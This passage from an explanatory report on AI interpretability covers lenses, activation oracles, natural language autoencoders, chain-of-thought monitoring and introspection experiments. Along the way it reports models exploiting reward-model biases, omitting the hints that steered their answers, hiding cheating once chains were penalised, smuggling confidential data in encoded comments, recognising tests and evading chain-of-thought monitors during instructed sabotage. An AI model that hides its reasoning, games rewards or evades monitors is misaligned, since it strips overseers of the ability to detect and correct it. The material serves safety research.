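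After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. Erasing 176 such patterns returned the trained model's score to 0.22 on the first test and left the untrained model's score at 0.25. On the second test, a similar operation raised the trained model's score only to 0.23, so part of the improvement must have come from something else.

Nanda thinks the training provides little evidence about the workspace, because other theories could have suggested the same method. This is a fair criticism of the evidence from improved behaviour. The effect of erasing the patterns is more specific evidence, because it links most of the first improvement to concepts the model could have put into words.

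Peters objected to AI explanations because the systems that give them, unlike people, do not start to live up to their stated reasons. In this experiment, learning to give reasons did change a model's behavior. But the developers made this change by adjusting the model's weights, and a model that explains a decision to Lucie does not train itself on the explanation.

### What a list of words leaves out

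The lens can only output tokens from the model's vocabulary, so we see familiar words and word fragments whether or not the model is using familiar concepts. Sometimes the words make no sense in context. The evidence for readable representations therefore comes from the swaps, where changing a word's pattern changes the model's answer in the way we would expect from the word's meaning.

The lens may not show a concept that has no token of its own. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up as two separate words that the reader has to connect. Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model with open weights, has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, such as "what does it mean". Nanda and two junior researchers found that these tokens appeared in the lens's output after ambiguous sentences. When they suppressed the tokens, the model was less likely to recognize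 the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" and more likely to praise the nutritional value of eggs. The finding is preliminary. If it holds, models that work mainly in English may represent the same question in a form the lens can't show.

The lens also does not show how concepts fit together, which is the problem Chalmers raised about "kill" and "humans". If the lens listed "postcode", "debt" and "risk" while a model assessed Lucie's application, the bank would not know whether her postcode had counted against her. The bank could find out by replacing the pattern for her postcode with the pattern for another, but that would be an experiment on the model rather than a reading of its reasons. The lens does not show which concepts are beliefs and which are goals, either.

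In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or hold such content in a form that the lens can't decode.

Claude therefore only partly meets the strong reading of the claim. It computes with recognisable concepts when it has to combine facts or plan ahead, but as far as anyone can see, it doesn't use them when it continues a text. This still counts against the view that capable systems will not fit human vocabulary at all, because the fit is best in the deliberate reasoning that people most want to check. For the middle reading, the lens offers a translation that is often faithful but has large gaps. Whether a system must be legible to be safe is a separate question, since a model with a readable workspace could still do harm through its automatic processes.

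### What the invited experts concluded

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare the J-space with the human workspace. The two neuroscientists had worked out, with Jean-Pierre Changeux, how a network of neurons could implement Baars's idea. They call the J-space result a landmark in consciousness research because it turns their theory into a mechanism researchers can test. They are most interested in the fact that the workspace emerged in training without anyone building it in. They think it may be a general solution that both brains and machines reach when they have to reuse intermediate results.

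They also list differences. In people, information enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden, all-or-nothing jump in brain activity. The first draft of Anthropic's paper had no evidence of this in the model. Gurnee and colleagues later blended the input for two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, it switched sharply to one country or the other. This resembles ignition, though it does not show the competition between different thoughts that the theory also describes.

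Claude and humans also seem to differ in capacity, though the difference may be smaller than it first appears. About 25 lens vectors are active at once, whereas human working memory holds three or four items, but many of the 25 are near-synonyms or aspects of one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer.

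Dehaene and Naccache say the key difference is that a language model has no recurrence. In the brain, loops between regions can keep a thought active for as long as a person needs it. In Claude, information passes through the layers once for each token, and Claude can reason further only by writing something and reading it back. Dehaene and Naccache accept that a long stack of layers may partly substitute for a loop.

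Their suggestions also led to a new test of deliberate control. Claude read a passage that hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and had to either name the country or avoid naming it. Erasing the "France" pattern in the earlier workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it fail to avoid the name about five times as often. Claude apparently needs the concept in its workspace to hold back an obvious answer.

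Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status, are more cautious about the word "workspace". They accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what happens next, and they note that Claude lacks the clearly separate processors that a workspace is supposed to connect. The difference matters for monitoring, because if all deliberate reasoning passes through one channel, watching that channel could be enough to catch a plan. If the lens instead picks out many influential concepts that work in different ways, it may miss others.

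### Other models and better lenses

Nanda's team also repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported, and instructions to think about something had a moderate effect. The multilingual results replicated, but the poetry and arithmetic results did not, possibly because the team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, so these swaps were not good evidence of step-by-step reasoning. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. He still finds the case for some kind of working memory in language models overwhelming, but doubts some of the finer claims about its structure.

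The lens did much worse on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, it ranked the correct answer lower than the simpler logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. Too little data is unlikely to be the reason, because fitting the lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made no real difference, and on larger models even ten texts work almost as well as a thousand. Small models may have no such workspace, or only a rudimentary one. Gurnee and colleagues leave that question open.

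Researchers have since improved the lens. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how errors spread through the calculation of the Jacobians, which gives clearer words in early layers and picks up some concepts that the original misses. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*, which adopts that change and also improves the averaging. The original lens gives every position in every text equal weight, although some contribute mostly noise. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly means discarding the clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also filters out words that keep turning up for no good reason.

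In their tests, the J++ lens found the hidden steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the work as preliminary. The J++ lens is still one table per layer, so other researchers can use it wherever they used the original. It still produces separate words, whereas methods such as natural language autoencoders can describe how the concepts are related. Those methods take more compute, however, and their descriptions sometimes include false details.

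## Translating a model's activations into sentences

A sentence can show how concepts fit together, which the Jacobian lens's separate words can't. Several research groups have therefore trained language models to take in another model's activations and describe them in prose. An accurate description would satisfy the middle reading of the claim and supply much of what Chalmers wanted in a thought log. But the translator is also a language model, and it can write a convincing sentence whether or not the activations support it.

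### Learning from known answers

The most direct way to train a translator is to give it activations paired with correct descriptions. To create such examples, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, gave a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They paired the activations with questions whose answers follow from the instruction, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and trained a second model, the decoder, to answer the questions from the activations.

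Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training and called the result an activation oracle. It is a copy of the model whose activations it reads, with extra training. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the recorded activations to the oracle's residual stream at those placeholders. The training examples, about a million in total, include the *LatentQA* questions and yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive. In other examples, the oracle gets activations from a stretch of text and must produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after that text.

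The researchers tested their oracles on 20 models that others had trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The word appeared nowhere in the text, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from models with secrets. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside a model.

Even so, the training data limit what an oracle can learn. Each activation needs a known correct answer, which in practice comes from the text the model was reading. As with probes, nobody can supply labels for the model's private doubts or goals, so an oracle can describe those only if it generalises from examples about tone and sentiment.

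An oracle can also score well without revealing anything about the model. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the language model Llama 3.1 8B the original text and the questions from a common test, but no activations. It answered 64% correctly, the same share as a decoder that read the activations. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the oracle may work out the text from the activations and then answer from the text.

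To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries and favourite foods, and trained only the target model on their biographies. The decoder then got every question about these people wrong. When the researchers instead trained the decoder on such biographies, it gave the favourite food listed in the biography 45% of the time while reading a model that had not been trained on any of them. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, because there were at most ten foods to choose from, but a faithful decoder would have had nothing to report. The oracles with broader training did recover some biographical facts that only the target model had learned, but a reader can't tell from an oracle's answer whether the information came from the target model or from the oracle itself.

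Oracles can also fail by leaving things out or being too vague. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether an oracle can put it into words, and examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a safety test in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

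### From activation to text and back

Natural language autoencoders don't need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented the method in May 2026. They reasoned that a good description of an activation should contain enough information to rebuild it. The method works like this:

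1. Record an activation h from one layer of the target model, typically about two-thirds of the way through, and scale it to length 1.
2. Give h to the verbalizer, a copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for a description, and h takes the place of one token in that prompt. The verbalizer writes a text z of four or five short passages.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, a copy of the target model that stops at the layer h came from. From the text alone, it produces a list of numbers, AR(z), as its guess at h.
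4. Measure the squared distance between h and the guess, and train both copies to make it smaller.

With E for the average over many activations and descriptions, the quantity to minimise is:

`L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²`

This doesn't work with fresh copies, because the verbalizer hasn't been trained on activations in place of words and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore began with a "warm start". They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

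After the warm start, the two copies train together. Each training step adjusts the reconstructor slightly to bring the numbers it produces closer to the correct ones. The verbalizer can't learn this way because it chooses whole words, which can't be changed by small amounts, so it learns by reinforcement. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation. If one leads to an error of 0.2 and another to 0.4, training makes descriptions like the first more likely.

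The verbalizer isn't asked a question, so its input contains no hint about what the reader expects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as a major advantage over oracles. Simply rewording the questions changed their own oracles' scores by up to 10 percentage points. When asked about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up account about memorable brand names.

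### What a score of 0.7 leaves out

The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE. It compares the reconstructor's error with the error of always guessing the average activation, h̄:

`FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²`

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstructor that ignores the text and always outputs the average activation scores 0. The autoencoders for Claude scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

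A reconstruction that scores 0.7 is still more than half as far from the real activation as the average is. If the squared distance between an activation and the average is typically 1, a score of 0.7 means a squared error of 0.3, or a distance of √0.3 ≈ 0.55. After the warm start, when the score was 0.35, the distance was √0.65 ≈ 0.81.

The missing 30% might be noise that the model never uses, or it might be what a safety team most wants to know. In principle, a translation could score 0.9 while leaving out the whole J-space, which is small but important to Claude's reasoning. Recovering the other 70% doesn't show that the sentences are true either, because the score only measures how closely the reconstructed activations match the originals.

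### Why the score doesn't require truth

The loss does not require the text to be readable or true. Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they can converge on any code that the first can produce and the second can decode.

Suppose Lucie's lender has only two equally common internal states. The activation is (1, 0) when the lender refuses someone for their postcode and (0, 1) when it refuses them for their debts. An honest verbalizer writes "postcode" for (1, 0) and "debts" for (0, 1). The reconstructor turns each word back into the original activation, so the error is 0 and the FVE is 1.

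Suppose that the verbalizer swaps the two words and the reconstructor learns the swap. The verbalizer writes "debts" for (1, 0), and the reconstructor turns "debts" back into (1, 0). The error is again 0 and the FVE 1. The text is in perfect English, but its readers will believe the wrong reason for every refusal.

A separate reconstructor that uses the words in their normal sense could expose the code. It would turn "debts" into (0, 1), at a squared distance of 2 from the real activation. The average activation, (0.5, 0.5), is at a squared distance of 0.5, so the FVE would fall to 1 − 2/0.5 = −3.

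Two features of the training discourage such codes. The first is the warm start, which teaches the verbalizer to write sensible summaries. In early runs without it, the text sometimes degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went up. The second is a penalty that reduces the verbalizer's reward as its choice of words for an activation moves away from what it would have written after the warm start. A verbalizer that had learned to write "postcode" for (1, 0) would therefore lose reward for switching to "debts". The penalty would be just as large if it had learned the wrong word at the start and switched to the right one. Readability and truth therefore both depend heavily on the warm start, and Claude wrote the summaries for it by guessing from the text, without seeing any activations.

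Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much the starting point matters, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. They asked Claude to write false summaries for the warm start, then trained the autoencoder as usual. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for one with a normal start, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible given the text. In the autoencoder with a normal start, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

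Training removes statements that carry no information. When Zhang and Turner made every summary end with a demand to destroy Carthage, the demand disappeared within the first 12% of the reinforcement learning. A sentence that is the same in every summary takes up space without helping the reconstructor, but a false sentence can help a great deal if it varies with the activation.

A few true words may account for most of the score in the false-start result, so it doesn't prove that the pair had invented a code. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it was writing falsehoods. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, the part about that last word, scored 0.67.

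Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the information wasn't hidden in odd word choices or in the order of the passages. However, this test would miss the swapped code, because paraphrasing or translating "debts" keeps its meaning. The reconstructor would still map "she owes a lot", in English or French, to "postcode".

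*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) studied such cases using small artificial models that read stories made by filling in blanks from a list, so the true content of each activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the pair developed a code of false wording that the reconstructor relied on. When Dingeto used a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their influence. These are toy models, and no one has shown that the autoencoders for Claude contain such codes. But the result makes the swapped words in Lucie's case more than a theoretical worry, and testing for such codes requires only a second reconstructor.

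### Tests on Claude

The score can't show that a description is true, so the evidence for these autoencoders has to come from other tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Claude started the second line, the verbalizer's description of its activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation at the line break. Claude ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" in about half of the trials.

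This shows that the text described something that influences the rhyme. The other half of the trials show that the match was loose, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit may also have just made Claude more likely to write "mouse".

Another experiment avoids this weakness. The researchers told Claude that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked for an odd number. Claude nearly always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the verbalizer's text to say that even numbers led to a penalty, Claude gave odd numbers much more often, though the edit named no number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captured a belief. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) replies that the internal state could equally be a record of the instructions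 or a tendency towards certain outputs, since any of these would respond to the edit the same way. The experiment was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of Claude.

The most convincing case involved early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the verbalizer's text mentioned Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue, and Claude still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to suspect a problem nobody had known about, that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which independently confirmed what the verbalizer's text had suggested.

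Developers also use the method to check whether Claude recognises safety tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions in coding, although Claude never voiced the suspicion. The figure was 26% on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations. A run counted if the text for at least one of 50 randomly chosen tokens suggested awareness, so the percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled and are better for comparing situations than for estimating how often Claude suspects a test.

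As expected, measured awareness in those comparisons fell or stayed level when the researchers made test questions more realistic. It rose when they strengthened a pattern linked to being tested and fell when they weakened it. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that merely tracked artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way. At least once, the measure has also registered the topic of testing as a suspicion of being tested. It flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, and in both the user was designing a test for AI.

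In the auditing benchmark, an AI investigator had to explain the odd habits of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Like the model in which the Jacobian lens found "reward" and "bias", this version secretly aimed to exploit biases in the program that scored its answers. Without access to the training data, the investigator found this motive in 12–15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in fewer than 3% with only other tools. An autoencoder for a later layer described individual habits but never mentioned the scoring program.

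The descriptions also appear to bring out knowledge a model doesn't report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to name the native language of people who had written essays in English. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays.

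### Invented details

The same explanations contain many false statements. One explanation about the rabbit couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Another named a specific chronicle that wasn't mentioned in the passage, which was about Korean historical records. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the false claims are usually related to the subject of the text. Zhang and Turner report that, for the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, the original text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims that named a person or thing, and 24% of claims about details.

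Autoencoders for open models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four that Anthropic released and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of their claims. This measure could penalize a true statement about the model's own processing, since the text can't confirm it. But many of the errors were inventions. For a sentence giving a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation included the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

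These explanations were still useful. Another language model that saw only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. A wrong name can still indicate that the passage is about a person's name. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* similarly reports that about 90% of the specific details were false but that the reconstructor relied on them. For instance, if the text said that Mike was alive, the verbalizer tended to write that James was alive.

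Studies differ on how further training affects false claims. In Anthropic's experiments, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, false claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. They reduced the problem by having the reconstructor use the description to clean up a noisy copy of the activation, instead of producing a single guess. This rewards descriptions for ruling out alternatives. With this change, the share of unsupported claims fell from 84% to 72% for one model, from 78% to 61% for another, and from 81% to 73% for the third.

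Bazzani and Mossing used a language model to reward the verbalizer's true claims and penalise its false ones near the end of training, and accuracy improved substantially. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague.

When Anthropic's researchers read these texts, they trust themes more than details, and they give more weight to a claim that recurs at several tokens, because recurring claims are true more often. They check claims about the model's input against the input itself, and they look for confirmation of anything important by another method. Deleting a true claim tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a single claim is true.

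The evidence for these rules comes entirely from claims about the text the model was reading, because only those can be checked against the text. It is unknown whether the rules work for a claim like "the model is trying to hide its mistake." A verbalizer that tended to report deception everywhere would repeat that claim from token to token, so its mistakes would pass the test of recurrence.

### From useful to faithful

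A description of an activation is useful if it helps the reader find things out, but it is faithful only if it gives the activation the role it really plays. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description in which a state responds to words like "sorry" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, in which case the part about softening bad news could be false without changing the score.

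Suppose the text for Lucie reads "refusing because the repayments are too high". The separate reconstructor in Dingeto's test would show whether the words carry their normal meaning. The bank could then edit the text to say that the repayments are affordable, and add the resulting difference to the lender's activation. If the text is faithful, this should make the lender more likely to approve her, and an irrelevant edit, such as one about the length of her form, should not. The bank should also look for cases where rival descriptions predict different decisions. If the lender might really be reacting to her postcode, an applicant with the same postcode but low repayments would help decide between the two descriptions.

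The translation should also pass a version of Nisbett and Wilson's test of self-knowledge by predicting the lender's decisions better than an outsider who has seen only the application. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, the open model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether changes like this would alter a model's behaviour. Claude did no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the conversation alone.

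The autoencoder's text usually mentioned both the feature the researchers changed and the behaviour it caused, but it explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. The tools sometimes led Claude to a correct prediction, but they misled it about as often.

The descriptions could still be true despite this result. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If they are right, Lucie could have a perfectly faithful translation of the activation and still not learn from it whether a different postcode would have got her the loan.

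Translations that describe hidden goals are harder to check, because there may be no safe way to create the situation that would reveal those goals. Researchers can plant a goal and see whether it appears in the translation, as they did in the auditing benchmark. But Nanda's warning about narrow training applies here too, and nobody knows the real goals of a model in ordinary use well enough to check the translation against them.

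## What models say about their own reasoning

People can also read what the model itself writes instead of using a translator. Most current language models write a chain of thought before they answer a hard question, and afterwards they will answer questions about their reasons or inner states. Both kinds of report are in ordinary sentences and take little effort to read. If these reports were faithful, they would satisfy the middle reading of the claim without any tool for reading activations.

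### When a model has to write its reasoning down

A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next token. Suppose Lucie's lender has to calculate her repayments at three interest rates, compare each with her income, and allow for another loan that ends next year. If that takes more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text works as the model's memory, and a wrong figure in it usually leads to a wrong answer. This kind of chain of thought is part of the reasoning, unlike an explanation given afterwards, which only comments on it.

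Developers use other models, called monitors, to search chains of thought for signs of bad behaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this a unique opportunity for AI safety because monitors can look for an intention to misbehave. They add that monitors miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile.

A model's written reasoning is a fragile guide to how it reached its answer, because a model doesn't always need to write its reasoning down. When it doesn't need to, it may leave its reasons out of the text, or settle on an answer first and then write an argument for it.

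### Hints that models use but don't mention

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues first demonstrated that a model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. They showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples with the options reordered so that the correct one was always (A), and then asked a new question. The models became more likely to pick (A) even when it was wrong. In their chains of thought, they justified (A) on its merits and almost never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% with this trick and a similar one in which the user suggested an answer.

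Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a similar test on models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned them in under 2% of their chains of thought.

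Models can answer many multiple-choice questions with few or no written steps, so they could use the hint without mentioning it. The low rates show that models often omit a reason they could have given, but not that they could do a long calculation without writing out the steps.

### GPT-6 Astra

By late 2026, models could do much more without writing anything down. The most detailed evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company published when it released the model in September. OpenAI had one model act as a monitor while another did a task. The monitor then answered a question about the task, such as whether the other model had cheated on a coding problem. The researchers knew the right answer, and they scored the monitor with a measure called g-mean²:

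`g-mean² = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)`

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears none of the honest work.

When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol for most chain lengths. Most of the gap was due to Astra's shorter chains, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed and were sometimes empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap mostly disappeared when the researchers compared long chains of equal length.

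In other tests it didn't. On one set of health questions, researchers changed the prompt in a way that shifted Astra's answers, and even its longer reasoning chains gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the change. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the change's influence more often than Sol's did. Astra also used milder language than Sol about cheating. It often described a workaround in its code as normal modularisation, while Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

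A monitor that saw only actions and final outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. In one test, Astra behaved no better than Sol but was easier to catch. Both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, but Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments on a web page, while Sol used subtler methods, such as acrostics. When the monitor could see everything, it generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

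OpenAI also tested Astra with its written reasoning switched off. Astra could do far more tasks than earlier models, including some that required an immediate numerical answer and so left no room to write out intermediate steps. Separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning, measured by the time a person would need, may have grown about tenfold.

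### Chains written to order

Monitoring also depends on the model being unable to shape its chain of thought at will. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading models had little control over theirs. The researchers gave models a problem and an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words, and counted how often the models followed the instruction.

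Six months later, OpenAI found that Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Sol had done so in 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one example, Astra was asked which official people called the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer.

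Nobody could learn from that chain of thought how Astra found the answer, but the test asked for an irrelevant chain, and the question called for only a single fact. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the steps of a hard problem inside ordinary, unrelated text. Models therefore seem able to hide their reasoning only on tasks they can do without writing it out, but the number of such tasks is growing.

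Models' control over their chains of thought may also have gone unnoticed for some time. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test didn't exist yet.

In further tests, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage its computer systems during an ordinary coding job and hide the sabotage from monitors. Astra was much better than Sol at evading a monitor that read only the chain of thought, but it almost never evaded a sensitive monitor, built for the test, that also saw its actions. Astra sometimes shortened its chain of thought just because it learned that a monitor would read it.

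These findings come largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade the monitors. OpenAI regards Astra as better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation of 54,218 of the company's own coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. Some of that drop could be because Astra is harder to monitor. This is more of a worry for deliberately poor work, which looks like an honest mistake, than for actions such as deleting data, which are visible whatever the chain of thought contains.

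After Astra's release, safety researchers complained that it did less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report such changes.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the wider trend

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 also solves more problems than its predecessors without putting its reasoning into words, so Anthropic looks for some of the model's reasons in its activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of a safety audit, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the tools' readouts connect this awareness to a specific choice the model made. Mythos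 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The blog post criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A score of 6 could mean that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, or only that it worded a reply differently. The figures also depend on the readouts, which can be wrong in the same ways as other descriptions of activations.

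AISI, which tests models from several developers before release, sees the same trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected when it warned of this in May.

### Why the chains are becoming less informative

Ordinary progress in training is part of what makes models harder to monitor by reading their chains of thought. Developers judge a newly trained model by its perplexity, which measures how uncertain it is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of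 thought, and concludes that chain-of-thought monitoring will become harder as models become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence for the same link and calls on all the leading laboratories to publish their figures. If the link holds, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because they are aiming for lower perplexity.

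A model's design also affects how much of its reasoning it needs to write down. The same post cites press reports that Astra is a "looped" model, which passes each token through the same layers more than once and so can take more steps before writing anything. But OpenAI is fairly sure that changes in architecture did not cause Astra's control over its chain of thought. It observed that this control grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

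Developers can make the chain a less reliable guide to a model's reasoning by rewarding or penalising what is written in it. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, describes a small training run that did this and was not part of any released model. By the end, signs of cheating in the model's solutions had risen by 26%, while words about cheating in its chains had fallen by 61%. The share of cheating that went unmentioned in the chain rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model had learned to write less about cheating, but not to cheat less. In a comparable run where the chain was not rewarded or penalised, mentions of cheating stayed about level.

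### Asking Claude whether it notices a thought

A chain of thought is a by-product of doing a task. People can also ask a model directly about its inner state, but the answer may be an imitation of the many people who describe their feelings and thoughts in its training data. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a way to check by putting a known state into the model. The experiment, called concept injection, works like this:

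1. Record Claude's activations as it reads a text in capital letters, then as it reads a control text. Subtract the second from the first. The difference, v, is a pattern for "all caps".
2. Explain to Claude that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it notices one.
3. Add a multiple of v to the residual stream at one layer, so that the activation h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. In control trials, add nothing.
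4. Check whether Claude reports an injected thought and names it correctly.

In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported what seemed to be an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and other Claude models succeeded less often. Opus 4.1 gave almost no false alarms in control trials, so the successes didn't come from a habit of saying yes.

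Three of Lindsey's four conditions for counting a model's report about itself as introspective are that the report is accurate, that it depends on the state it describes, and that this dependence runs inside the model. The second condition rules out a model's statement that it is a neural network if it says so only because its developers trained it to. The third rules out reports that a model bases on rereading its own output. If researchers make a model write obsessively about love and it reports the obsession only after rereading its sentences, the report doesn't count, because any reader could infer the same thing from the text.

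The last condition requires the model to represent the fact that it has the thought. If researchers push Claude towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, Claude may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because that is now the most likely word. Lindsey therefore asked whether Claude noticed an injected thought. To answer yes, the model has to form a judgement about its own state from a pattern about capital letters. Lindsey acknowledges that such an answer is only indirect evidence for the last condition.

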